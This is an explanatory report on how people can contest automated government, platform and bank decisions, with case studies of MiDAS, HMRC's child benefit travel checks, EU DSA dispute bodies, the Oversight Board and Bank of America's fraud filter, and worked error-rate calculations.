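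Agencies can still resist tribunal rulings. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies and found that none had publicly committed to learning from tribunal decisions. In October 2024 the social services department announced that it would review another group of old debts under its own interpretation of the law, although a tribunal ruling two months earlier had cast doubt on its method. The department was entitled to disagree with the tribunal, but a Federal Court judge had already said of Robodebt that the government should have either heeded the tribunal or appealed, so that a court could settle the question.

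### MiDAS: fraud findings against people who never replied

Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide that people had committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, its system, MiDAS, checked claims, including ones up to six years old, for conflicts with other records. In a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that MiDAS also averaged a quarter's pay over weeks in which they had earned nothing. When the system found a conflict, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and it could treat a failure to answer within ten days as fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work.

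Fraud requires intent, and silence is very poor evidence of it. Michigan could demand a penalty of four times the overpayment, so an alleged overpayment of $2,000 could become a debt of $10,000. The state later acknowledged that it had imposed large fines automatically, without a human double-checking the computer's conclusions (Bridge Michigan (2024)). It collected the money from people's pay and tax refunds. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, which kept them from appealing on time (Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)).

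The error rate most often quoted for MiDAS is 93%. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, that figure comes from the state's initial review and applies to findings that no human had checked. The auditor's figure looks similar, with only 8% of appealed fraud findings upheld, but it covers only people who managed to appeal.

The state later completed a review of 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that the state reversed 85% of the accusations. Robert Charette, writing in IEEE Spectrum in 2018, gives 85% as the error rate for only the 40,195 cases that software decided alone. In the other 22,589 cases, which involved staff, 44% of the findings were wrong, which makes the overall error rate about 70%. The rate may have been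 lower in those cases because staff prevented some errors, or because they handled clearer cases.

The automated findings ended a few months after claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court, and that case settled in 2017. Compensation took much longer because the state fought a separate class action up to the Michigan Supreme Court, which ruled in 2022 that the claimants could recover damages. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the class action began.

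Michigan Public (2022) reported that some people whom the state had falsely accused could not share in the settlement. The settlement covered only people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. Michigan gives people six months to bring such a claim against the state, and the lead claimant sued on 9 September 2015. People who had lost money earlier were too late, although some of them had never received proper notice of the accusation.

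### Child benefit and the missing return flight

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose it, but HMRC may not hear from a family again until the child is 16. After a pilot in 2024, HMRC began using Home Office travel records to look for parents who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Between August and October 2025 it opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended the benefit at the start of each, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

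HMRC says that staff, not software, made these decisions. However, staff stopped every one of these payments before the parent could reply, and earlier checks had removed only 5% of the travel matches, so in practice the match determined who initially lost the money.

The travel records listed people who had booked a flight, including those who then cancelled. They did not cover ferries, trains or the land border with Ireland, so a parent who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin seemed never to have returned. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who lost her payments after a short trip to Italy. HMRC investigated 826 parents in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them were eligible for the benefit.

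HMRC already held records that could have cleared many families. In the pilot, experienced staff had looked for evidence of continuing work in payroll data before opening an enquiry, which removed 13% of the matches. Those staff were not available for the full launch, so HMRC used temporary workers, decided that the check was too difficult for them, and moved it to the end of the process. It also failed to notice that the Home Office was now searching five years of travel instead of one. When HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check in the autumn, it cleared 5,327 families, 22% of the total, without needing any documents from them.

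Other parents had to prove where they lived. HMRC had expected eligible families to face a "small additional administrational burden". For travel to most European countries, they received a 14-page letter with 73 questions, which nobody had tested on parents. They had to find bank statements, travel tickets and letters from a school and a doctor.

Formal complaints about child benefit did not rise, so they gave HMRC no warning, but calls from parents in the exercise rose from 132 in one week of mid-September to 3,205 in the last week of October, while journalists and members of Parliament took up their cases. Within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, HMRC stopped opening enquiries, let parents confirm their eligibility by phone, and apologised. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each. It could not tell the auditors the average time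 families had waited for their money.

By 27 July 2026 HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and found 14,400 parents eligible and 9,300 ineligible, according to a letter from its chief executive, Marks (2026). These figures are uncertain. HMRC ended payments to parents who did not reply, so some of the 9,300 may have been living in the UK all along, and some of those who confirmed their eligibility by phone may have moved abroad. HMRC still found many incorrect payments using the travel data, and it puts the savings at £60 million.

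In March 2026 HMRC restarted the checks under new rules. It looks at payroll records first, and parents have a month to reply before it suspends payments. If they don't reply, they have another month before it makes a final decision. They need two kinds of evidence instead of four, and since April they have been able to send it online. HMRC now also uses ferry and rail records, and leaves out people in Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland. It began with 50 cases a week and had a separate team check every one. By late July it had closed about 650 of the new cases and found almost half of them ineligible, compared with 39% in 2025. That suggests better targeting, but about 3,450 new enquiries were still open, and early results from the first launch were misleading. Only 8% of the cases closed by the end of November 2025 were ineligible, because HMRC had cleared eligible families first.

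### Two systems that ask before they decide

E-Verify compares a new worker's details with US social security and immigration records. If the details do not match, the result is provisional. The employer must tell the worker in private, and a worker who wants to contest the mismatch has eight federal working days to contact the relevant agency. Meanwhile, the employer may not dismiss the worker or cut their pay because of the mismatch. The result becomes final only if the worker does not contest the mismatch or cannot resolve it.

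The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, examined E-Verify's results in 2010. In the 2009 fiscal year, E-Verify immediately confirmed 97.4% of more than 8.2 million checks. About 22,000 workers successfully contested a mismatch, and about 189,000 received a final negative result. The immigration agency did not know how many of those 189,000 had no right to work, chose not to contest, or never heard about the mismatch from their employer. Westat, a research firm that evaluated E-Verify for the government, estimated that about 6% of final negative results were wrong, which would be roughly 11,000 people. On these old figures, contesting cleared about two-thirds of the eligible workers who got a mismatch, and the other third could lose their jobs.

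The weak point is that workers depend on their employer to pass on the notice, and the employer may find it easier to hire someone else. In Westat's interviews, some workers said their employer had never told them about it. Since 2013 E-Verify has also emailed workers directly, but only if the employer has entered their email address.

The EU Settlement Scheme relied less on a single notice because applicants started the process themselves. A program checked tax and some benefit records for evidence that they had lived in the UK. Applicants with five years of residence received permanent settled status, and those with less received temporary pre-settled status. If the records had gaps, applicants could upload documents such as payslips or bills. The Home Office told its caseworkers to look for reasons to grant applications. People who applied on time kept their existing rights while they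 waited for a decision.

The program's typical mistake was harder to spot because it looked like a successful application. Suppose a woman had lived in Britain for six years and spent three of them at home with small children. The search did not cover child benefit, so it might find only the three years she worked, and the program would offer her pre-settled status. She could add evidence of the other years, but she might accept the offer without realising she was entitled to settled status. Nobody would count this as a refusal, and she would have no obvious reason to appeal.

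People with pre-settled status originally had to apply again before it expired or lose their rights. The Independent Monitoring Authority, a public body that protects EU citizens' rights in the UK, challenged this rule in the High Court and won in December 2022. The Home Office then began to extend the status automatically, and in 2025 it started using official records to upgrade some people to settled status without a new application. The case affected everyone with pre-settled status because an institution brought it and challenged the rule itself.

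### Who should prove what, and who should pay meanwhile?

An agency should first check the records it already holds, then ask the person only for what those records can't show. HMRC's payroll check is the clearest evidence, since it would have spared 5,327 families an enquiry. Agencies still sometimes need to ask for proof. HMRC had no complete record of who lived in the UK, and thousands of parents were receiving money they were not entitled to. In Robodebt and MiDAS, agencies treated their own failure to reach someone as evidence against that person. Missing data and unanswered letters should lead to another attempt at contact, not to a finding of debt or fraud.

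Continuing to pay a small weekly benefit during a dispute can cost an agency little. If HMRC had given all the parents four weeks to reply before stopping anything, and each had one child, the 9,300 ineligible parents would have received about £1 million more at the 2026 rate of £27.05 a week. That is less than 2% of the £60 million that HMRC expected to save, and it could have tried to recover the money. Instead, every four weeks of suspension cost each eligible family £108, or about £1.6 million in total if all 14,400 had their payments suspended for that long. The balance would be different for a large single payment to someone who may disappear with it.

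Winning an individual case seldom changes a system unless someone has a duty to act on the result. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 disputes over AI systems and found that success was often partial or reversible. Institutions denied the harm, defended the algorithm, restricted ways to challenge it, or made limited concessions. The researchers chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so their sample probably leaves out agencies that quietly corrected a fault after the first complaint. Their finding fits what happened with Robodebt.

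The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that senior managers get a quarterly report on how often the tribunal overturns their agency's decisions and on cases that are settled or withdrawn. Settlements belong in that report because an agency can settle to avoid a ruling. Under a stricter rule, each time the tribunal ruled against the agency and gave reasons, the agency would have a fixed period to either appeal or apply the ruling to similar cases. If a tribunal held that a shared birth date and a similar name could not prove Novak's income, her benefits office would have, say, 60 days to appeal to a higher court or stop using such matches to cut off anyone's rent support.

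## How do appeals against online platforms work in practice?

In December 2025 a photographer in Czechia asked an outside body to review Facebook's removal of a photo of a nude person with blurred nipples. Meta's rules allow such photos, and Meta put this one back in March 2026. The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives platform users more routes of appeal than Novak has against her benefits office, but the outside body could only recommend a result.

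### From the removal to a court

When Facebook removes a photo, Article 17 requires it to send a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the rule the photo broke and the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automation, and explain how to appeal.

The photographer then has at least six months to complain to Facebook for free. If the complaint shows that the removal was a mistake, Facebook must reverse it. Facebook and Instagram users will soon be able to argue their case more fully. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission announced binding commitments that Meta must carry out within four months (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). People who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will get a text box for their reasons and be able to attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits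 to binding EU reporting measures* (2026).

A user can also take the dispute to any certified dispute settlement body that covers the platform and the type of complaint, even without complaining to the platform first. National regulators certify these bodies and can revoke the certification, but only after letting the body respond, according to the legal text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. A body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must cooperate in good faith but does not have to follow the ruling.

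Only a court can force Facebook to restore the photo. The photographer may sue at any stage.

| Route | What it can do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | Tells the user what to dispute and where | The platform |
| Internal complaint | The platform can reverse its own decision | The platform |
| Dispute settlement body | Recommends a result | The platform; the body may charge the user only a nominal fee |
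| Court | Orders the platform to act or pay compensation | The user at first; in many countries the loser repays the winner's costs |

If a dispute body rules for the user, the platform must also repay the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses owes the platform nothing unless they clearly acted in bad faith. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) report in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that by September 2026 there were eleven certified bodies, all free to users, and that platforms paid whether they won or lost. They argue that the fees reward bodies for the number of cases they handle, not for quality as intended. Sullivan has led an industry association for platforms' trust and safety work and would naturally be concerned about platforms' costs, but the fees do give bodies an incentive to handle more cases.

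Charging platforms only when they lose could bias dispute bodies toward users. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), a body that opened in September, says platforms will pay for decisions against them. If it earned nothing when a platform won, it would have a financial reason to rule for users. Users also choose which body hears their appeal, so one that often sides with them may attract more cases. A fixed fee for each properly reasoned decision, whoever wins, would remove the first incentive, and regulators could check a sample of the decisions for quality.

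### What Appeals Centre Europe decided

The photographer went to Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body based in Dublin. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Its staff ask the platform for the disputed content and decide whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. In this case they recommended that Meta restore the photo but show it only to adults.

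Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*, and about 12,400 of them were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average. After reviewing the content, it overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases and upheld it in 1,193. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content, so the Centre made a default decision for the user without examining whether the platform had been right.

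Leaving out the defaults gives an overturn rate of

1,714 ÷ (1,714 + 1,193) = 59%

and counting them as overturned decisions gives

(1,714 + 7,378) ÷ 10,285 = 88%

The Centre uses 59% as its headline figure, which is better than the figure that includes default decisions. A default decision shows that the platform failed to send the file, but the original removal or suspension may still have been correct. The 59% has a weakness too, because platforms influence which cases the Centre can review. If the Centre had been able to review all 10,285 cases, the rate could have been anywhere from 17% to 88%.

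The average also combines very different disputes, since users can ask the Centre either to restore something of their own or to take down someone else's post that a platform has refused to remove.

| Dispute | Eligible disputes | Decisions after review | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
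| Post left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Most of the reviewed cases therefore concerned posts that somebody wanted removed, so the 59% is weak evidence about the photographer's chances. The Centre sided with the user in 48% of reviewed removals for nudity or sexual activity (111 of 229).

A few organisations also strongly influence the results. Three groups that monitor hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about posts left up, and the Centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them. These groups look for posts that break the rules, so their success shows that platforms miss a good deal of hate speech, but not what share.

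The number of disputes is growing quickly. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the Centre received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. Platforms still handle far more complaints internally than any outside body.

### Why nobody looked at the suspended accounts

People who had lost an account brought 44% of the eligible disputes, more than any other group. Almost none of them got a review of the facts. About 5,000 of the 7,378 default decisions were in their disputes. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

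The Centre asks for the last piece of content that led to the suspension. Platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find it, although the user has supplied the details that the Centre and the platforms agreed were enough to identify it. Sometimes they send only the user's profile bio, which is of little use. In other cases they argue that a ban for repeatedly sharing bad content falls outside Article 21, but the Centre disagrees.

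Part of the difficulty may be that the Centre's request suits disputes about a single post better than disputes about an account. If a platform bans someone for many violations over a year, the last post explains little. A platform may also ban an account that has never posted anything because of its profile picture. A reviewer needs the whole enforcement history, including each post, the rule applied to it and the penalty. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that some platforms struggle to track their decisions from start to finish and to compile such histories. A platform that saved a case record with every penalty could send those records to the reviewer without having to search for them.

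YouTube gave privacy as its reason for withholding material. This is a fair concern when a dispute involves someone else's video or private information about a third party. It is weaker when the user who posted the video requests the review, since that user can agree to share it. A data-sharing agreement can cover both cases by limiting who sees the material and for how long. The Centre and YouTube finalised one after October 2025, and YouTube then sent its first items.

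The Centre had earlier named YouTube as the least cooperative platform. YouTube objected that the Centre had not reviewed all the flagged content, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube was right that an unreviewed case does not prove a moderation error, but the Centre could not review videos that YouTube had not sent.

A user who wins by default may see no change. The Centre says frustrated users write to it every week, and it does not receive consistent information about whether platforms restore their accounts. A stronger rule would make a platform lift the suspension after a default until it produces the file, except for accounts that pose a serious risk to others. This rule would require a change in the law.

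Some of the worst cases never get that far, because the Centre does not accept disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material. If hackers took over a European user's account and posted abuse images, as apparently happened to the Juneteenth group in the United States, the Centre would not take the case. Meta's new commitments do not solve the problem of wrongful account bans either (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*).

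### Do platforms carry out the rulings?

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, asks platforms what they did after each case. Eder and colleagues report its figures for 2025. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice to platforms. Both organisations benefit if people see dispute settlement as valuable, so outsiders should check the figures against the platforms' own reports.

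User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1% of cases that received a substantive legal review. Platforms' failure to send material also affected the results. When User Rights needed restricted content from a platform, it made 66% of its decisions without full information, and nearly all of those favored the user.

In 64.9% of cases, the platform ended up treating the content as User Rights thought it should. This share was almost 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. The share of users who got what they asked for was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta.

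The first measure counts cases in which the platform carried out a ruling against it, corrected itself before a ruling, or had its decision upheld by User Rights. It is easily mistaken for the share of adverse rulings that a platform obeys, which can be much lower. Suppose 100 people bring disputes against one platform. It corrects 50 decisions before a ruling, wins 20 cases and loses 30, and carries out 20 of the 30 rulings against it. The first measure is then 90% and the second 70%, close to TikTok's results, although the platform obeyed only two-thirds of the rulings against it.

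The gap between TikTok and Meta is too large for this to explain. A Meta user who went to User Rights had less than a 7% chance of getting the result they wanted, even though the reviewers usually sided with users. The photographer was lucky that Meta acted on the Centre's recommendation. The companies' caseloads may differ, and Meta may have had better reasons for rejecting some rulings, but it should publish those reasons.

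The Centre's experience suggests that organisations fare badly too. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the disputes from the three monitoring groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. In the other cases, they rejected the decision or did not reply.

Early correction works better where platforms use it. At the start of a case, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision before a ruling. This settled 35.8% of completed cases, more than half at one platform but about 2% at another. The photographer could have had the picture back within days this way. The platform's staff also see the user's explanation, which the internal complaint may have left out.

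A study for the European Commission concluded in November 2026 that the out-of-court dispute settlement system is operational but depends on good-faith cooperation, according to the Commission's summary, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*. The study examined eligibility, fees, the exchange of case information, how platforms tell users about the dispute bodies, and how rulings are implemented. In December the Commission began collecting evidence for a wider evaluation of the DSA, including internal complaints and dispute settlement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). The most useful change would be to require each platform to tell the user and the dispute body, by a fixed date, whether it has carried out a ruling and, if not, why.

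### The Oversight Board examines a ban

Meta funds the Oversight Board, which operates worldwide and separately from the DSA. Until 2026, the Board reviewed decisions about posts but not about whole accounts. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published in June, was the Board's first decision on a permanent ban.

Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The Board found that these were credible threats to shoot her and upheld the ban. It also upheld the removal of those posts and three others, including one that used an anti-gay slur against politicians.

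The Board was much more critical of the procedure. Meta did not review the threats promptly, and it acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. Even then, Meta needed two internal reviews to deal with the bullseye posts. Someone who knew no one at Meta would probably have had no way to reach those reviewers.

The Board thought the delay also harmed the account holder's due process, because earlier penalties might have given him more chances to change his behaviour. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but only by stopping him from broadcasting live. Instagram has no temporary suspension between this restriction and a permanent ban. Many users cannot broadcast live anyway, because the feature requires more than 1,000 followers.

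Users would also struggle to work out the rules. Meta records strikes for violations. One of its pages says five strikes may lead to a 30-day restriction on creating content, while another says ten. Meta can also ban someone for a single "egregious" violation, but the Board found no clear framework for deciding what qualifies, so two reviewers could reach different results on the same facts.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations. It set out principles for Meta and other platforms instead:

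- Users should be able to see their violations, the reasons for a ban and the status of an appeal, even after losing the account.
- Platforms should disclose any part that automation or a government request played.
- People should be able to appeal in writing, and borderline cases should have priority for human review.
- Transparency reports should separate bans for a single violation from bans for accumulated strikes.

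The Board also says an appeal is ineffective if the same automated process receives the same inputs again. This is a concern at Meta, where Constantin reports that AI often handles appeals.

Meta welcomed the Oversight Board's decision, noted that the Board had upheld the ban, and promised initial responses after a review, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. This did not commit Meta to any particular change. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member McConnell credits Meta for an AI support assistant that helps users see why a post was removed and how to appeal.

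This case is poor evidence of how Meta treats people it bans by mistake. Meta chose it, the ban was plainly justified, and the Board received no statement from the account holder. But many of the more than 750 public comments came from people who said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material, given them no explanation or rejected their appeals within moments. The Board did not investigate these claims, so they can help identify possible problems but not estimate how common they are.

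In June the Oversight Board still had no mandate to hear appeals from banned users. It announced a second account case in December, about an Instagram profile picture of Romanian fascist leaders. The Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) labels this a "User Appeal", but according to the text, Meta referred the case and the user never appealed. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in future account cases. It would learn more about mistakes if it picked some of those cases at random from users' rejected appeals.

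### When users misuse the appeal system

A spammer can file thousands of complaints to keep banned posts in dispute, and a harasser can keep reporting someone in the hope that the platform will remove their posts. Each baseless complaint takes time that reviewers could spend on valid ones. Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act therefore requires platforms to stop processing reports or complaints from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. The platform must warn them first, and the suspension may last only for a reasonable period.

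The threshold for a manifestly unfounded complaint is high. Under the DSA's recitals, a layperson must be able to see that the complaint is baseless without any real analysis. The photographer could have lost and still had a reasonable argument. So could most people whose posts the Centre reviewed, since it upheld about half of the removals. Misunderstanding which cases are eligible is not abuse either. User Rights rejected 4,281 of its 8,749 cases as inadmissible, and about half of those rejections were for cases outside Article 21, whose limits remain unclear to many users.

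A platform must also consider the proportion of complaints that are baseless, how serious the misuse is and, where it can, what the person intended, as well as the number of complaints. If one user files ten complaints, nine of them baseless, and an anti-racism group files 500, 25 of them baseless, the group has filed more baseless complaints, but 95% of its complaints deserve an answer. After a Champions League match in March 2026, a non-profit called Vigilia Tech sent the Centre hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram. The Centre had reviewed 20 by the time of its report and sided with the group in all of them, but a simple limit on the number of complaints would have shut the group out.

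A platform that decides which complaints about itself are baseless has a conflict of interest. Its warning to a user should list the complaints it considers baseless, and someone who did not decide those complaints should approve any suspension. The user can still take a removed post to a dispute body. Users who act in bad faith there risk paying costs, which deters abuse without shutting out everyone who files often.

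### When the account is a job

A food courier who loses an account loses wages from the next shift. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, therefore requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, whereas the Digital Services Act requires human involvement only in complaints.

Suppose a delivery app's fraud detector flags a courier because her phone's location jumped across town. Under the directive, a member of staff must decide whether to suspend her. If an automated system supported that decision, the company must give her written reasons by the day the suspension starts and a contact person to discuss it with. She can request a review, and the company must give her a precise written answer within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the company must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her. It must also take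 steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it, a kind of duty that Australia's Robodebt scheme lacked.

These rules cover many self-employed workers as well as employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write them into national law. A directive binds governments, so if the courier's government misses the deadline, she generally cannot sue a private company on the basis of the directive alone. She would have to rely on existing national law or on the GDPR's narrower right to contest.

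A Seattle law that took effect in January 2025 protects app-based workers' income by requiring advance notice of deactivation. Companies must give 14 days' notice, except in cases such as egregious misconduct. They must also have a reasonable deactivation policy, provide the records behind the decision, and let workers challenge it before a human reviewer. If the courier earns €100 a day, five days a week, and clears her name after two weeks, she would lose nothing under a rule like Seattle's because she could keep working during the notice period. Under the directive, she could lose €1,000 in that time and would have to argue that correcting the decision includes paying her for the missed shifts.

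Notice also carries a risk, because a dangerous driver could keep working during those 14 days. Seattle therefore needs its exception for serious misconduct, but the exception gives companies a reason to describe ordinary disputes that way. A city can detect this by checking how often each company uses the exception and how many of those cases are later reversed.

Uber and Instacart sued before the law took effect, arguing that it was too vague and violated their right to free speech. In December 2024 a federal judge refused to block the law, which allowed workers to start using it. To find out how many got their accounts back, Seattle could require companies to report deactivations, challenges, reinstatements and days of lost work, and then ask a random sample of deactivated workers, including those who never filed a challenge, what had happened to them.

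## How can someone contest a fraud flag, a frozen account or a closed bank account?

On 4 May the benefits office pays Novak the €1,240 it owes her. That afternoon she sends €1,200 to her landlord, who has just changed banks. This matches a pattern that her bank's software checks for to detect *money mules*, people who let criminals pass money through their accounts. An unusually large payment has come in, and nearly all of it is going straight out to an account she has never paid before.

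Such checks can hold up much larger sums. *Property completion delayed by frozen digital bank account* (Loc, 2026) describes an Oxfordshire homebuyer who risked a delayed purchase because his wife's Revolut account held their £37,000 deposit. The digital bank had suspended the account for nearly three weeks while it carried out a "routine security review".

### From an alert to a closed account

Banks use software to check payments as customers make them. They do this *transaction monitoring* because the law requires them to look for money laundering and because they lose money to fraud. The table follows Novak's payment through the usual steps, though banks divide the work between software and staff differently.

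| Step | What happens to Novak | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A program compares each payment with fixed rules and her past behaviour | Software |
| Alert | The payment to the landlord scores above the bank's cut-off | Software |
| Block | The bank holds the €1,200 | Software, because the money would otherwise leave within seconds |
| Freeze | Her card and all her payments stop working | Software or staff |
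| Report | An officer decides whether the bank must tell the authorities | Staff |
| Closure | The bank ends her contract | Staff, often under a fixed policy |

The steps that hurt Novak first therefore tend to be automated. She may already be unable to buy food by the time anyone at the bank looks at her case.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a bank has 1 million accounts and criminals use 0.1% of them. Its detector catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

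True flags = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

False flags = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

Share of flags that are right = 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

About 92 of every 100 people the bank's detector flags are honest, even though the bank could truthfully say that the detector leaves 99% of honest customers alone. This happens because honest customers outnumber criminals by 999 to one. For half the flags to be right, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in every thousand honest customers.

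A flag like this is a good reason to review an account, but not to close it. Reviewing all 10,890 flags at 20 minutes each would take 3,630 hours, or a year's work for two to three full-time staff. If the reviewers cleared 90% of the honest customers and mistakenly cleared 10% of the criminals, the bank would act against 810 criminals and 999 honest people. The review would raise the share of criminals among those it acted against from 8% to about 45%, but most would still be honest.

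The length of a freeze also matters. If each correct flag saves €2,000, the detector saves €1.8 million. If a freeze costs an honest customer €20 a day in late fees, missed work and borrowing, the 9,990 false positives cost honest customers about €200,000 a day in total. On these figures, a one-day freeze is easy to defend, but after nine days honest customers have lost about as much as the freezes saved.

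### When the bank may not say why

When a customer asks why her card has stopped working, the law may forbid the bank's employee to tell her. Rules against *tipping off* prohibit a bank from telling customers that it has reported them to the authorities. In Britain, an employee who tells a customer about such a report can go to prison for up to two years if the disclosure is likely to harm an investigation. US law prohibits banks from revealing that they have filed a *suspicious activity report*.

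These rules make sense because a money launderer who learned of a report could move the money before the police acted. But honest customers aren't told either. A customer can't explain that the €1,240 was housing benefit if she doesn't know that this payment caused the problem.

A bank may not control how long it holds a customer's money. A British bank that suspects money comes from crime can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before paying it out. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it refuses, the bank must normally hold the money for another 31 days, and a court can extend this.

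Banks can sometimes tell customers more than they do. US regulators let them explain a closure as long as they do not disclose a suspicious activity report, according to Pratt (2026) in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*. Pratt wants to make such explanations compulsory, but if a bank explained every closure except those it had reported, customers who got no explanation could guess that they had been reported. The bank could avoid this by sending everyone the same message, but that message would have to be safe to send to a launderer, so it would tell Novak very little.

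The bank would do better to talk to her before anyone has formed a suspicion. When the alert appears, it can ask what the incoming money was for and whom she is paying, as it might with any unusual payment. She could photograph the benefits office's letter and her lease and send them within minutes. The bank could also publish a list of documents that commonly prove identity or the source of money, so customers can send them without knowing what the bank suspects.

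During a longer review, the bank could leave her money to live on by releasing the wages that were in her account before the suspicious payment arrived, or by letting her spend €150 a week. If it gave everyone flagged in the example that weekly allowance, criminals could take at most €135,000 a week, while honest customers could use about €1.5 million of their own money. UK law already lets banks make payments below a set amount from a suspect account without asking for consent each time.

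An outside reviewer can examine evidence that the customer isn't allowed to see. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, a free public alternative to the courts, can accept evidence from a bank in confidence and give the customer only a summary. Novak still couldn't answer evidence hidden from her, so the reviewer would have to test it for her, for example by asking her about all her recent large payments without saying which one mattered.

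### Bank of America's fraud filter

In 2020 Bank of America was paying unemployment benefits onto prepaid cards for 12 US states. During the pandemic, many more cardholders than usual reported money stolen from their cards. The law required the bank to investigate each report. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022), an investigation could include comparing where the transaction took place with where the cardholder lived, watching cash-machine footage and contacting the cardholder.

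On 28 September 2020 the bank began running these reports through an automated filter with three indicators. If a report met any one of them, the bank treated it as showing no error, and staff took none of the earlier steps. The bank also froze the account, so a cardholder who had reported a theft could not spend the benefits left on the card or receive new ones there.

The bank had reason to expect mistakes. In an internal presentation that month, it acknowledged that establishing fraud would take a detailed review of each account, which it called "unmanageable" at such volumes. It also applied the filter to old cases, and in California it took back more than 11,000 refunds it had already investigated and paid.

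Californians then had great trouble reversing a freeze. The bank's refusal letters did not mention the freeze, and some people never received any letter that did. To unfreeze an account, people generally had to prove their identity to the state's employment agency, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving only 1% of its calls. The bank had not warned the agency about the filter. Until March 2021, the bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

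Some people waited months for their money. The CFPB found that cardholders missed bills and paid late fees, and that some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

In March 2021 the bank replaced the freeze with a block, which it lifted once cardholders proved their identity to the bank itself. It could presumably have done this from the start. But an identity check does not show who withdrew the money, so it could not settle the original dispute. Until June, the bank kept rejecting reports solely because of the filter's result.

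The CFPB counted about 188,000 rejected reports from people the bank had wrongly turned down. This figure doesn't measure the filter's accuracy, because it leaves out the reports the bank was right to reject. The filter may have done better than the detector in the earlier example, because flags are more reliable when fraud is common. If 10% of accounts were fraudulent, about 91% of that detector's flags would be correct. Even if the filter was that accurate, the bank would still have broken the law, which required a reasonable investigation of each report.

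In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2022), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. The bank neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings. It had to refund the disputed money, pay a lump sum for the harm the freezes caused, and let people claim more through an independent administrator. The CFPB also barred it from rejecting a report or freezing a benefit card solely because of an automated filter, and required its branches to check Californians' identity in person.

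### Deadlines, notice and the ombudsman

Under the US law that Bank of America broke, a bank normally has ten business days to investigate a disputed electronic transfer. It can take up to 45 calendar days if it first credits the disputed amount to the customer, who can then use the money during the investigation. This longer limit rises to 90 days for shop purchases by debit card, transfers from abroad and new accounts. However, the law concerns transfers that a customer disputes, and sets no deadline for lifting a freeze.

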